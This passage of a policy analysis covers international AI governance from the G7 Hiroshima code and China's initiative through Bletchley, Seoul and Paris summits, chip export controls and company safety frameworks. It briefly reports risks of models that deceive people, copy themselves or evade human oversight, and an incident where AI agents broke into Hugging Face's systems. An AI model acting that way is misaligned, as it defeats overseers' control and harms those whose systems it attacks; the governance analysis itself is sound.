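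The G7's work began at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October its leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer code that explains how developers can apply them. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks companies to test systems before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and to watch for misuse afterwards. Companies should also protect model parameters against theft, share information about incidents with governments and other developers, and publish a report on every significant new release. Other provisions cover watermarks, technical standards, personal data and copyright, and developers are asked to give priority to problems such as climate change and global health.

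The code lists risks that testers should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber skills, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Companies should attend to these risks "as appropriate", which leaves them plenty of discretion. The code sets no compute threshold. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but it does not specify who decides which risks are substantial.

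### China's initiative, clause by clause

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the secretary-general, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records. The text does not name the United States, but several clauses in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) are hard to read as anything other than a reply to American policy:

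- **Equal rights.** All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". American chip controls, by contrast, depend largely on the country where a buyer has its headquarters.
- **Exclusive groups.** China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. The G7 and the Trade and Technology Council both presented their AI work as an expression of democratic values.
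- **Supply chains.** China also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which describes the chip controls as Beijing sees them.
- **Open source.** Countries should share AI knowledge and make the technology public on open-source terms. The leading American companies kept their best models closed, and open publication helps whoever is behind.
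- **Sovereignty.** Anyone who supplies AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". For an American company in China, that would mean accepting the content rules that Chinese chatbots already follow.
- **Representation.** Developing countries should have a greater voice, and the UN should discuss an international institution to govern AI. The G7 had no developing countries among its members.

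The Chinese text is close to the Hiroshima code on safety. It calls for testing according to risk, for systems that people can review and trace, and for AI that "always remains under human control". It also calls on major powers in particular to be prudent with military AI, which the G7's code for companies does not cover. Its weak point is the procedure China wants, in which decisions are made gradually and by consensus, with full respect for differences in national policy, so any government could block a rule it disliked.

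### Rivalry or chance?

Britain's summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. In the 15 days before it, the United States tightened its chip controls, Xi announced his initiative and the UN set up an advisory body on AI. On 30 October, the G7 released its code and Biden signed his executive order. VentureBeat noted the coincidence at the time in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

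Linklaters (2023) credited the Bletchley summit with creating momentum and considered the executive order the most striking example. The firm gave no evidence that any government had moved a date, and most of the initiatives had other reasons for their timing. The G7 had been at work since May under a Japanese presidency that ended in December. The Belt and Road Forum marked ten years of the infrastructure programme, and the chip rules updated controls issued the previous October. The executive order is the most likely exception, because signing it two days before the summit let the American delegation arrive with a policy of its own.

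The initiatives competed over who should be in charge. The G7 gave the follow-up work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards, while China wanted the UN to lead.

### Binding law or voluntary promises

The EU saw the voluntary code as a stopgap until the AI Act applied, but the United States had no comparable law on the way. On the day Vestager and Blinken announced their code, another commissioner, Thierry Breton, told Blinken that the world needed "global rules", according to Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023). The Hiroshima code accommodates both positions, since companies are meant to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and each jurisdiction can implement it in its own way.

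The best argument for voluntary commitments in 2023 was speed. As The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted, the EU's rules could not take effect before 2025, while models were improving every few months. Governments can also revise a code without amending a law, and a code can reach companies in countries that have no AI law. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI praised the code for extending the White House commitments of July 2023 beyond the United States. Inflection had already signed those commitments, so it had an interest in its foreign competitors making the same promises.

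A voluntary code, however, binds only the companies that choose to follow it. A careful company may pay for testing and delay while its rival does not. A law puts the same cost on everyone, and it also lets officials question companies, a power nobody has under the Hiroshima code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The EU's advantage has limits, though. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups and researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves.

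### What companies have reported under the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments promised in the code to propose ways to monitor whether companies followed it. They asked the OECD to design a reporting system, which opened in February 2025 with 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI content. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part.

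The OECD (2025) found that many of these organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. But in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 of the organisations' reports, which were between 9 and 60 pages long, and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some developers of the largest models, which had the most to disclose, referred readers to their own published policies and were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

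The questionnaire is partly at fault. Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions ask whether an organisation does something, but not exactly what it does. Thirteen organisations reported on the whole company, one mainly on particular models and the other ten on a mixture, so readers could not easily compare the reports. Bogen and colleagues recommended more specific questions, some quantitative measures, and a note of which parts an outsider had audited.

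The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler, has different questions for companies that build models and companies that use them, and takes account of AI agents. The main aim was to attract more organisations, especially small ones, and over 50 pledged to report. By the end of November the OECD had published 35 new reports, and about 44 organisations had reported at least once. Fewer than half of those that had pledged were on the new list. Amazon and Mistral were among those missing, though the OECD accepts reports at any time. Meta and xAI had not reported in either round, and the OECD listed no organisation as British in either round, although Britain helped to write the code.

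The reports reveal less about frontier AI than these numbers suggest. The participants include a preparatory school in South Korea, the Paris public transport operator and several consultancies. The OECD publishes what it receives without checking it, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The leading American developers did report, but California and the EU now require them to disclose much of the same information.

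The delay also weakens the argument that the code was the faster option. Governments agreed on it within months, but the first reports came out in spring 2025, only a few months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

### Chip controls and the right to develop

The controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 restricted an AI chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. The update of 17 October 2023, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), closed that gap in four ways:

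1. The speed of a chip's connections no longer matters. The rule restricts a chip if it exceeds a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to the chip's area. The second limit is there to catch designs that would split one powerful chip into several small ones.
2. An exporter that wants to sell certain chips just below the limits must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence.
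3. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever in the world it buys, so it cannot use a foreign subsidiary to avoid the rule.
4. The controls cover more types of chipmaking equipment and more countries, and 13 Chinese entities joined the list of restricted buyers.

The US bureau justified the controls by arguing that advanced AI could improve military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and support surveillance that violates human rights. It did not mention accidents or loss of control, so the controls were not an AI safety measure in the sense used here.

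Export controls on chips can still be defended as a safety measure. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects, whereas a model is a file that anyone can copy. A clear American lead might also reduce the pressure to race, if Roussel and colleagues are right that the pressure is greatest when two rivals are nearly level. And it would be odd for a government to ask a military competitor for restraint while selling it the chips it needs to catch up.

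Beijing's best reply is that the controls make restraint less likely. They restrict Chinese hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, and China has little reason to accept limits on frontier AI that would keep it in second place. If Beijing sees American talk of safety as an excuse to hold China back, it will not expect American restraint, and in a trust dilemma that will lead it to race. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, withholding chips will no longer give Washington leverage.

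China's objection in principle to export controls is weaker than its prediction about their results. Since August 2023 Beijing has itself required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, so it does not object to restricting supply as such. A right to develop AI also does not settle what a country owes its neighbours if its AI could harm them. The controls have held back China's computing power more than its models.

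The dispute continued after the administration that started it left office. On 16 November 2026, the week Trump was due in China, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over how far to restrict such sales. Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China even where Washington allows it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Xi again called for AI to stay under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according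 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Future catastrophes or present harms

In late 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing doubted that governments could soon agree on rules while they disagreed about what the danger was. Some worried about AI that might one day escape human control, others about deepfakes and disinformation already in circulation.

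People who wanted to start with present harms could cite existing victims as evidence. They suspected that talk of extinction suited the big AI companies because it drew attention away from copyright, privacy and discrimination, where those companies could lose in court. They could also argue that regulators learn from ordinary cases, and that a government that can't deal with a biased hiring tool is unlikely to cope with anything worse.

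One argument for putting extreme risks first is that nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Another is that international meetings are rare and short, so they should concentrate on what no country can handle by itself. A country can deal with a biased hiring tool through its own courts, but it cannot protect itself alone from a pathogen that someone designed abroad with AI. The second argument seems the better one for diplomacy, though it does not excuse governments for neglecting present harms at home.

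The Hiroshima code and the Chinese initiative both avoided choosing among risks by including them all. That helped them win support, but it lets a company write at length about the risks it is comfortable discussing. Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms and IT services companies had described their ethics committees and legal reviews thoroughly but said little about the dangers of frontier models.

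The distinction has since become less clear. When the G7 wrote its code, AI that acts outside its developer's control was a hypothetical danger. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That November, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited the attack as a reason to pursue global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk.

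### Like-minded clubs or universal membership

A small group can move faster than a large one, and its members can show each other test results that they would never show a rival. In 2023 the G7 included the home countries of nearly all the leading developers outside China. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe democratic leaders' agreement on a whole policy package as a promising sign of international alignment. A small group can also add members later. The G7's Friends Group, whose members support the Hiroshima principles, had grown to 57 countries by January 2026.

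But most of those countries joined after the G7 had written the text, and their support does not make up for China's absence. Only organisations from OECD members and certain partner countries could take part in the first reporting round, which left out China. No Chinese organisation had appeared on the OECD's list by the end of November 2026, so the process has no reports from the developers of the leading open-weight models. Universal membership, which China demands, would fix that, but it would bring a consensus rule under which the least willing government determines how fast the others can move.

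Governments in a group based on shared values can still disagree. At Luleå, the United States wanted tougher language on China than the EU would accept, and the joint statement used weaker language, according to South China Morning Post's *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech*.

Pax Silica is a US-led alliance to secure the supply chain for AI, which the Trump administration wants to turn into a broader economic security pact. In November 2026, EU governments objected to its vague definitions, its use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk that it would limit their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

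## What did the Bletchley Park summit achieve?

At the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day, ten of those countries and the EU, a group of allies that did not include China, met leading AI companies and planned how governments would test new models.

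### Sunak's aims and the narrow agenda

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had a team of AI researchers in government and, he said, "privileged access" to the leading companies' models, but he had no large market with which to impose rules and no chips to withhold. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said he wanted governments to agree on a first international statement about the nature of AI's risks and to nominate experts to report on the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. In the longer run, he wanted countries to check together that AI systems were safe before companies released them. He also expected British leadership in AI safety to bring jobs and investment.

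Rishi Sunak had hoped in the summer to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*. By October he was in no hurry to regulate AI even in Britain. Chatham House described the government's stated objectives as relatively modest in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). It thought any "London effect" on global AI governance would at first have to rely on Britain's convening power and the example it set.

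Britain concentrated the agenda on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. The UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains that other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, were already working on wider harms such as bias and disinformation, and that Britain did not want to duplicate their work. The organisers planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came.

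The narrow agenda also had a diplomatic advantage. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, suggest that governments may unite more easily over vague long-term risks than over copyright or election disinformation. They meant this as a criticism, but it is a good reason for a host to choose those risks as the topic. No government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon, but Britain and China would have struggled to agree on what counts as disinformation.

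### The invitation to China

Calls for Sunak to invite China had begun by July, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that when he did, Liz Truss, a former prime minister from his own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies. Other lawmakers asked why a technological rival and military threat should attend meetings about sensitive technology.

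Sunak answered that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that excluding China would not slow its development of AI, and that global rules would mean little unless China signed them.

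The two sides disagreed partly because they had different kinds of meeting in mind. Officials have good reason not to compare the weaknesses of their defences in front of a rival, but they reveal little by discussing general risks. Britain dealt with the objection through the summit's timetable.

Under the UK government's programme for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the wider group met on the first day for an opening session and eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. According to the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), the misuse group thought that GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for less skilled people. The loss-of-control group thought that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models, and it raised the possibility of pausing some kinds of development.

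On the second day Sunak met a much smaller group. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, Italy, France, Germany, Australia, the EU and the UN among those due at his first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. AI companies came to the second session. Meanwhile, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held talks with her foreign counterparts.

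Britain advertised China's presence on Wednesday but kept quiet about it on Thursday. China's delegate, the vice-minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in Thursday's handshakes or group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be suitable for China. But on 3 November Wu's ministry said that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain would not comment. Hall and Ray place Wu in the leaders' closed meetings, though he may have been in Donelan's instead, which would have better suited his rank.

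### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu used the opening session to promote Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He said all countries, "regardless of their size and scale", had an equal right to develop and use AI, according to the official translation Reuters quoted. He also repeated the initiative's calls for open-source AI and a greater voice for developing countries, and asked for an international mechanism with broad participation.

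Wu was milder than Xi's initiative. In it, Xi claims equal rights for countries of any "social system", a phrase missing from Wu's sentence as Reuters quoted it. Xinhua's official account, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, contains no complaint about American chip controls, although the United States had tightened them two weeks before the summit.

Another Chinese participant was less keen on open source. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable leaps in AI's abilities, asked how anyone could prevent the misuse of large models that are open to everyone, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. According to his group's summary, nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release. Western and Chinese scientists could therefore agree on a question that divided companies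 and governments within the West. Meta, for example, took Wu's side and published its models openly. Yi also proposed that every country have a safety institute and that the institutes form a network.

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI much as Britain had, but adds some narrower systems with harmful abilities. The signatories acknowledge a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Their main concerns are cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They accept that nobody fully understands what the models can do and that many of the risks are international by nature.

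Sunak called this the first international statement about the nature of all these risks. The claim needs some qualification, because the G7's code, published two days earlier, already listed biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and China's initiative already called for human control. The summit's new contribution was a single text that the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all accepted.

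The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. The governments resolved to meet again in 2024 and to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. They also undertook to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries to deal with them. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

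Much of the wording matches positions that the participants already held, which helps explain how they could all sign it.

| Wording in the declaration | Whose position it matched |
|---|---|
| "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Britain, which wanted no new law yet |
| "classifications and categorisations of risk" | The EU, whose AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers |
| "common principles and codes of conduct" | The G7, which had just published both |
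| "bridging the digital divide" and building capacity in developing countries | China, and the developing countries at the summit |
| "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Any government that did not want others to write its rules |

The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. It sets no compute threshold and prohibits no model capability. It does not require governments to test models or report incidents, or companies to delay a release, and it creates no institution. It does not mention open-weight models, which participants discussed, or military AI, which they at least touched on.

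Participants also discussed far stronger measures than their governments had agreed to. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas they left for later meetings. Several people thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proven safe, or should test models during training as well as afterward. Another idea was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

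The roundtables could not have shaped the declaration. eNCA reported that the summit began with the declaration's publication, so officials had settled the text before the delegates sat down to talk. Agreeing a text in advance is normal in diplomacy, and it made a public failure less likely. The declaration is therefore evidence of what Britain's negotiators could get everyone to accept before the summit, not of what the discussions changed.

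### The plan to test models

The second day's text was more demanding than the first day's but covered fewer governments. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

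Developers remained responsible for testing their own models. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for abilities that could endanger national security, public safety or society. They planned to build their own testing capacity, exchange staff and work towards common methods and standards. They would also share results, when it was safe, with other countries where a model would be used.

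Suppose an American company had built a model with strong hacking skills and wanted to sell it in Britain. Under the statement, the US government would have had the main responsibility for seeing that outsiders tested the model, and would have planned to share the results with the British government if it judged that safe. Britain would have kept its right to protect its citizens. But the statement would not have obliged the company to delay the release, or either government to stop it, if the tests had gone badly.

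British officials described the result in stronger terms than those in the statement. According to the chair's summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and Sunak called this a landmark agreement in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the statement, governments only "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances".

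Britain got a firmer commitment from seven leading laboratories, which agreed to let its new AI Safety Institute test their next models before deployment, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This mattered because most of the companies were American, and the statement gave the leading role to the government of the country where a model is developed. Without its own access, Britain would have depended largely on what the US government chose to share.

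Eighteen of the countries that backed the declaration, including China, India and Brazil, did not join the testing plan. Alibaba and Tencent were on the UK government's guest list for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) but were not among the companies in the plan. China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had stayed out. One likely reason is that the plan describes cooperation between governments "with aligned interests". Test results are also sensitive. A report on how well a model can attack a power grid is useful to an attacker, so both Washington and Beijing would have found it hard to hand one over.

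The summit's effect on trust between the United States and China was limited. China gave up almost nothing by signing the declaration, so its signature gave Washington little reason to expect Chinese restraint, and Beijing learned no more from the American one. Shared test results would have been better evidence, but only allies planned to exchange them, which left China out.

### The American announcements

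Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute on 26 October, and Biden signed his executive order four days later. On the first morning at Bletchley, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American safety institute. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, she also promised a formal partnership with the British one.

That afternoon Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity, but asked whether other harms were not existential too, such as a pensioner losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm or a father going to prison because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk,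 which directly challenged the scope that Britain had chosen. She also said that American domestic policies should "serve as a model for global policy".

According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Harris spoke away from Bletchley to get more press attention. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive. A British official replied that the United States had told Britain about its institute months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak welcomed a second institute. Martin thought Britain, as the smaller country, should be quietly proud if its summit had pushed the superpower to act.

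The official reply is plausible, since Raimondo offered the partnership in the same speech, but it does not support Britain's claim to lead. The executive order gave the American government a legal right to information that Britain could get only by asking. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure. Sunak had also sought Biden's backing for the summit before he announced it.

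The EU also came to promote its own policy. "I came here to sell our AI Act", said Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, according to Gulf Times. The Americans brought an executive order, the Europeans a draft law and the Chinese a global initiative. Bringing all three together was an achievement for Britain, but none of them needed its help to write their rules. The American institute, which resembled the one Sunak had announced, was the clearest move towards Britain's approach.

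### Verdicts at the time

Sunak's supporters pointed first to China's attendance. At the close, Sunak recalled that "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China" and that others had said agreement was impossible. "Both were wrong", he said. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government noted that nobody had been able to count on concrete announcements beforehand. CSIS thought that China's participation had established a common language for discussing shared interests, but doubted that Britain could be an independent arbiter for long, because British policy and commercial interests are so close to America's.

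The common language was a modest but real achievement. China had endorsed a text that discusses misuse and loss of control largely in terms that Britain chose. Western diplomats could cite it later, as could Chinese scientists like Yi Zeng when they argued for more attention to these risks in China.

Critics objected that the declaration was not binding. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that it would have no real impact on regulation, and that the EU's draft law, Biden's order and the G7's code all had more substance. Her prediction has held up well, since each government's own politics shaped the rules that followed far more than Bletchley did. Martin thought that people expected too much because the word "summit" suggests exhausted leaders bargaining until 4am over a binding text, when Bletchley was closer to a conference. Sunak answered that governments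 had to understand the models before they could write sensible laws. That is a fair argument against detailed safety rules in 2023, but a poor one against compulsory reporting of tests and incidents, which is one way for governments to gain that understanding.

The guest list caused more anger. More than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter, according to NEN's *Experts convene for day one of first global AI Safety Summit*. They complained that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected by AI were marginalised. Half of the 40 companies and industry groups invited had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The official list includes no trade unions. Hall and Ray welcomed the presence of governments such as Brazil,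 Kenya and Nigeria but found few non-government participants from developing countries. Organisations had at most a month's notice, while British visas took three weeks on average.

The organisers replied that a useful discussion had to be small, and that they had listened to many more people beforehand. The UK government's summary of engagement before the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) records 24 events, with partners such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. But the events' stated purpose was to hear "the widest range of domestic voices", so they did little for a researcher in Nairobi who could not get a visa in time.

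The complaint about present harms is harder to judge. The organisers could point out that one of the eight roundtables dealt with elections, bias and inequality, that ministers discussed deepfakes on the second day, and that the declaration mentions fairness, privacy and bias. Martin, who was otherwise friendly to the summit, worried about the balance of effort. He argued that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day.

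Three years later, his analogy looks weaker. Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face, both in 2026, suggest that the frontier risks on Britain's agenda were less speculative than the summit's critics thought. That does not excuse the guest list, because people outside the big laboratories had as much to lose from those risks as those inside.

Before the summit, Chatham House suggested that an offer from another AI power to host the next one would be a good sign. South Korea and France each agreed to host one. But Menon told Bloomberg that a summit's success depends more on the follow-up than on the event, and Britain would now have to share control of the follow-up with both countries.

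## What happened to the summits after Bletchley?

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by about three times as many countries as Bletchley's, but it mentions no severe risks. The Seoul summit produced the most detailed text on such risks and the companies' most specific promises.

### Seoul widens the agenda

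South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak led an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Bletchley had concentrated on safety, and the two chairs added innovation and inclusivity as priorities.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The signatories, which included the United States, the EU and Britain but not China, were the same governments that had planned at Bletchley to test new models. The declaration supports creating more AI safety institutes, and an annex sets out the leaders' ambition to link them in a network.

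Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia joined at this stage, but China again did not. Neither text gives a reason for China's absence. The leaders' declaration includes a promise to promote democratic values, which would have been awkward for Beijing, but the ministers' statement contains no such promise.

The ministers were more precise about severe risks than the Bletchley signatories. They recognised that a model could be dangerous if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also worried about models able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

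The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

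Sixteen companies made parallel promises on the summit's first day. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was the only Chinese company to sign. This was a small advance on Bletchley, where no Chinese company had joined the testing plan.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to frontier models. It asks each company to do five things:

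1. Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including protection of unreleased parameters against theft.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.
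5. Publish all this as a safety framework before the summit in France.

For example, a company might decide that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company can add filters and test again. It can release the model if it judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold. If no filter works, the company has promised to stop.

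Each company sets its own threshold and assesses whether its model has reached it. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, and the less cautious one could then sell its model. Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, said companies' thresholds needed to be "interoperable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

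Companies may withhold details from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home government, defined as that of the country where they have their headquarters. None of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain, so although Britain had helped to negotiate the commitments, they gave it no special claim to the information.

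### Which companies kept their promise

METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in August 2024. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, according to METR (2025). Anthropic began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, but the increase from three companies to twelve suggests that a public deadline helped to spread the practice.

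Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not among the twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, although four more had joined the commitments since Seoul. That left at least eight of the 20 signatories without a framework ten months after the deadline.

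IBM and Samsung could argue that they had no frontier models for a framework to cover. Zhipu's absence matters more because it left the process without a published framework from any Chinese company.

The frameworks that did appear have much in common. METR found that the companies it studied set thresholds based on capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research. But the frameworks scored poorly when researchers assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%.

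Checking whether companies would keep their promise to stop is much harder than checking whether they have published a document. A company has to stop only if it finds that its own threshold has been crossed, and outsiders seldom see the tests. Anthropic initially refused to release Mythos to the public in April 2026, which was the sort of restraint the commitments call for, but its decision is weak evidence of how the other signatories would act.

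California and the EU have since given legal force to the pledge companies made at Seoul to write a framework. Ignoring the pledge risked only embarrassment, but California can fine companies that ignore its law.

### Paris turns to the public interest

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. President Emmanuel Macron brought together participants from over 100 countries. According to the final statement, they aimed to advance the public interest and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it.

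The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* sets priorities such as wider access to AI, less market concentration and less environmental harm. It announces a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcome an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and recognise a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

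The governments' joint statement has a short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The statement also does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by this date, although twelve companies had published their own around the deadline.

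The Prime Minister of Canada published the statement with the names of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories. China and the EU signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

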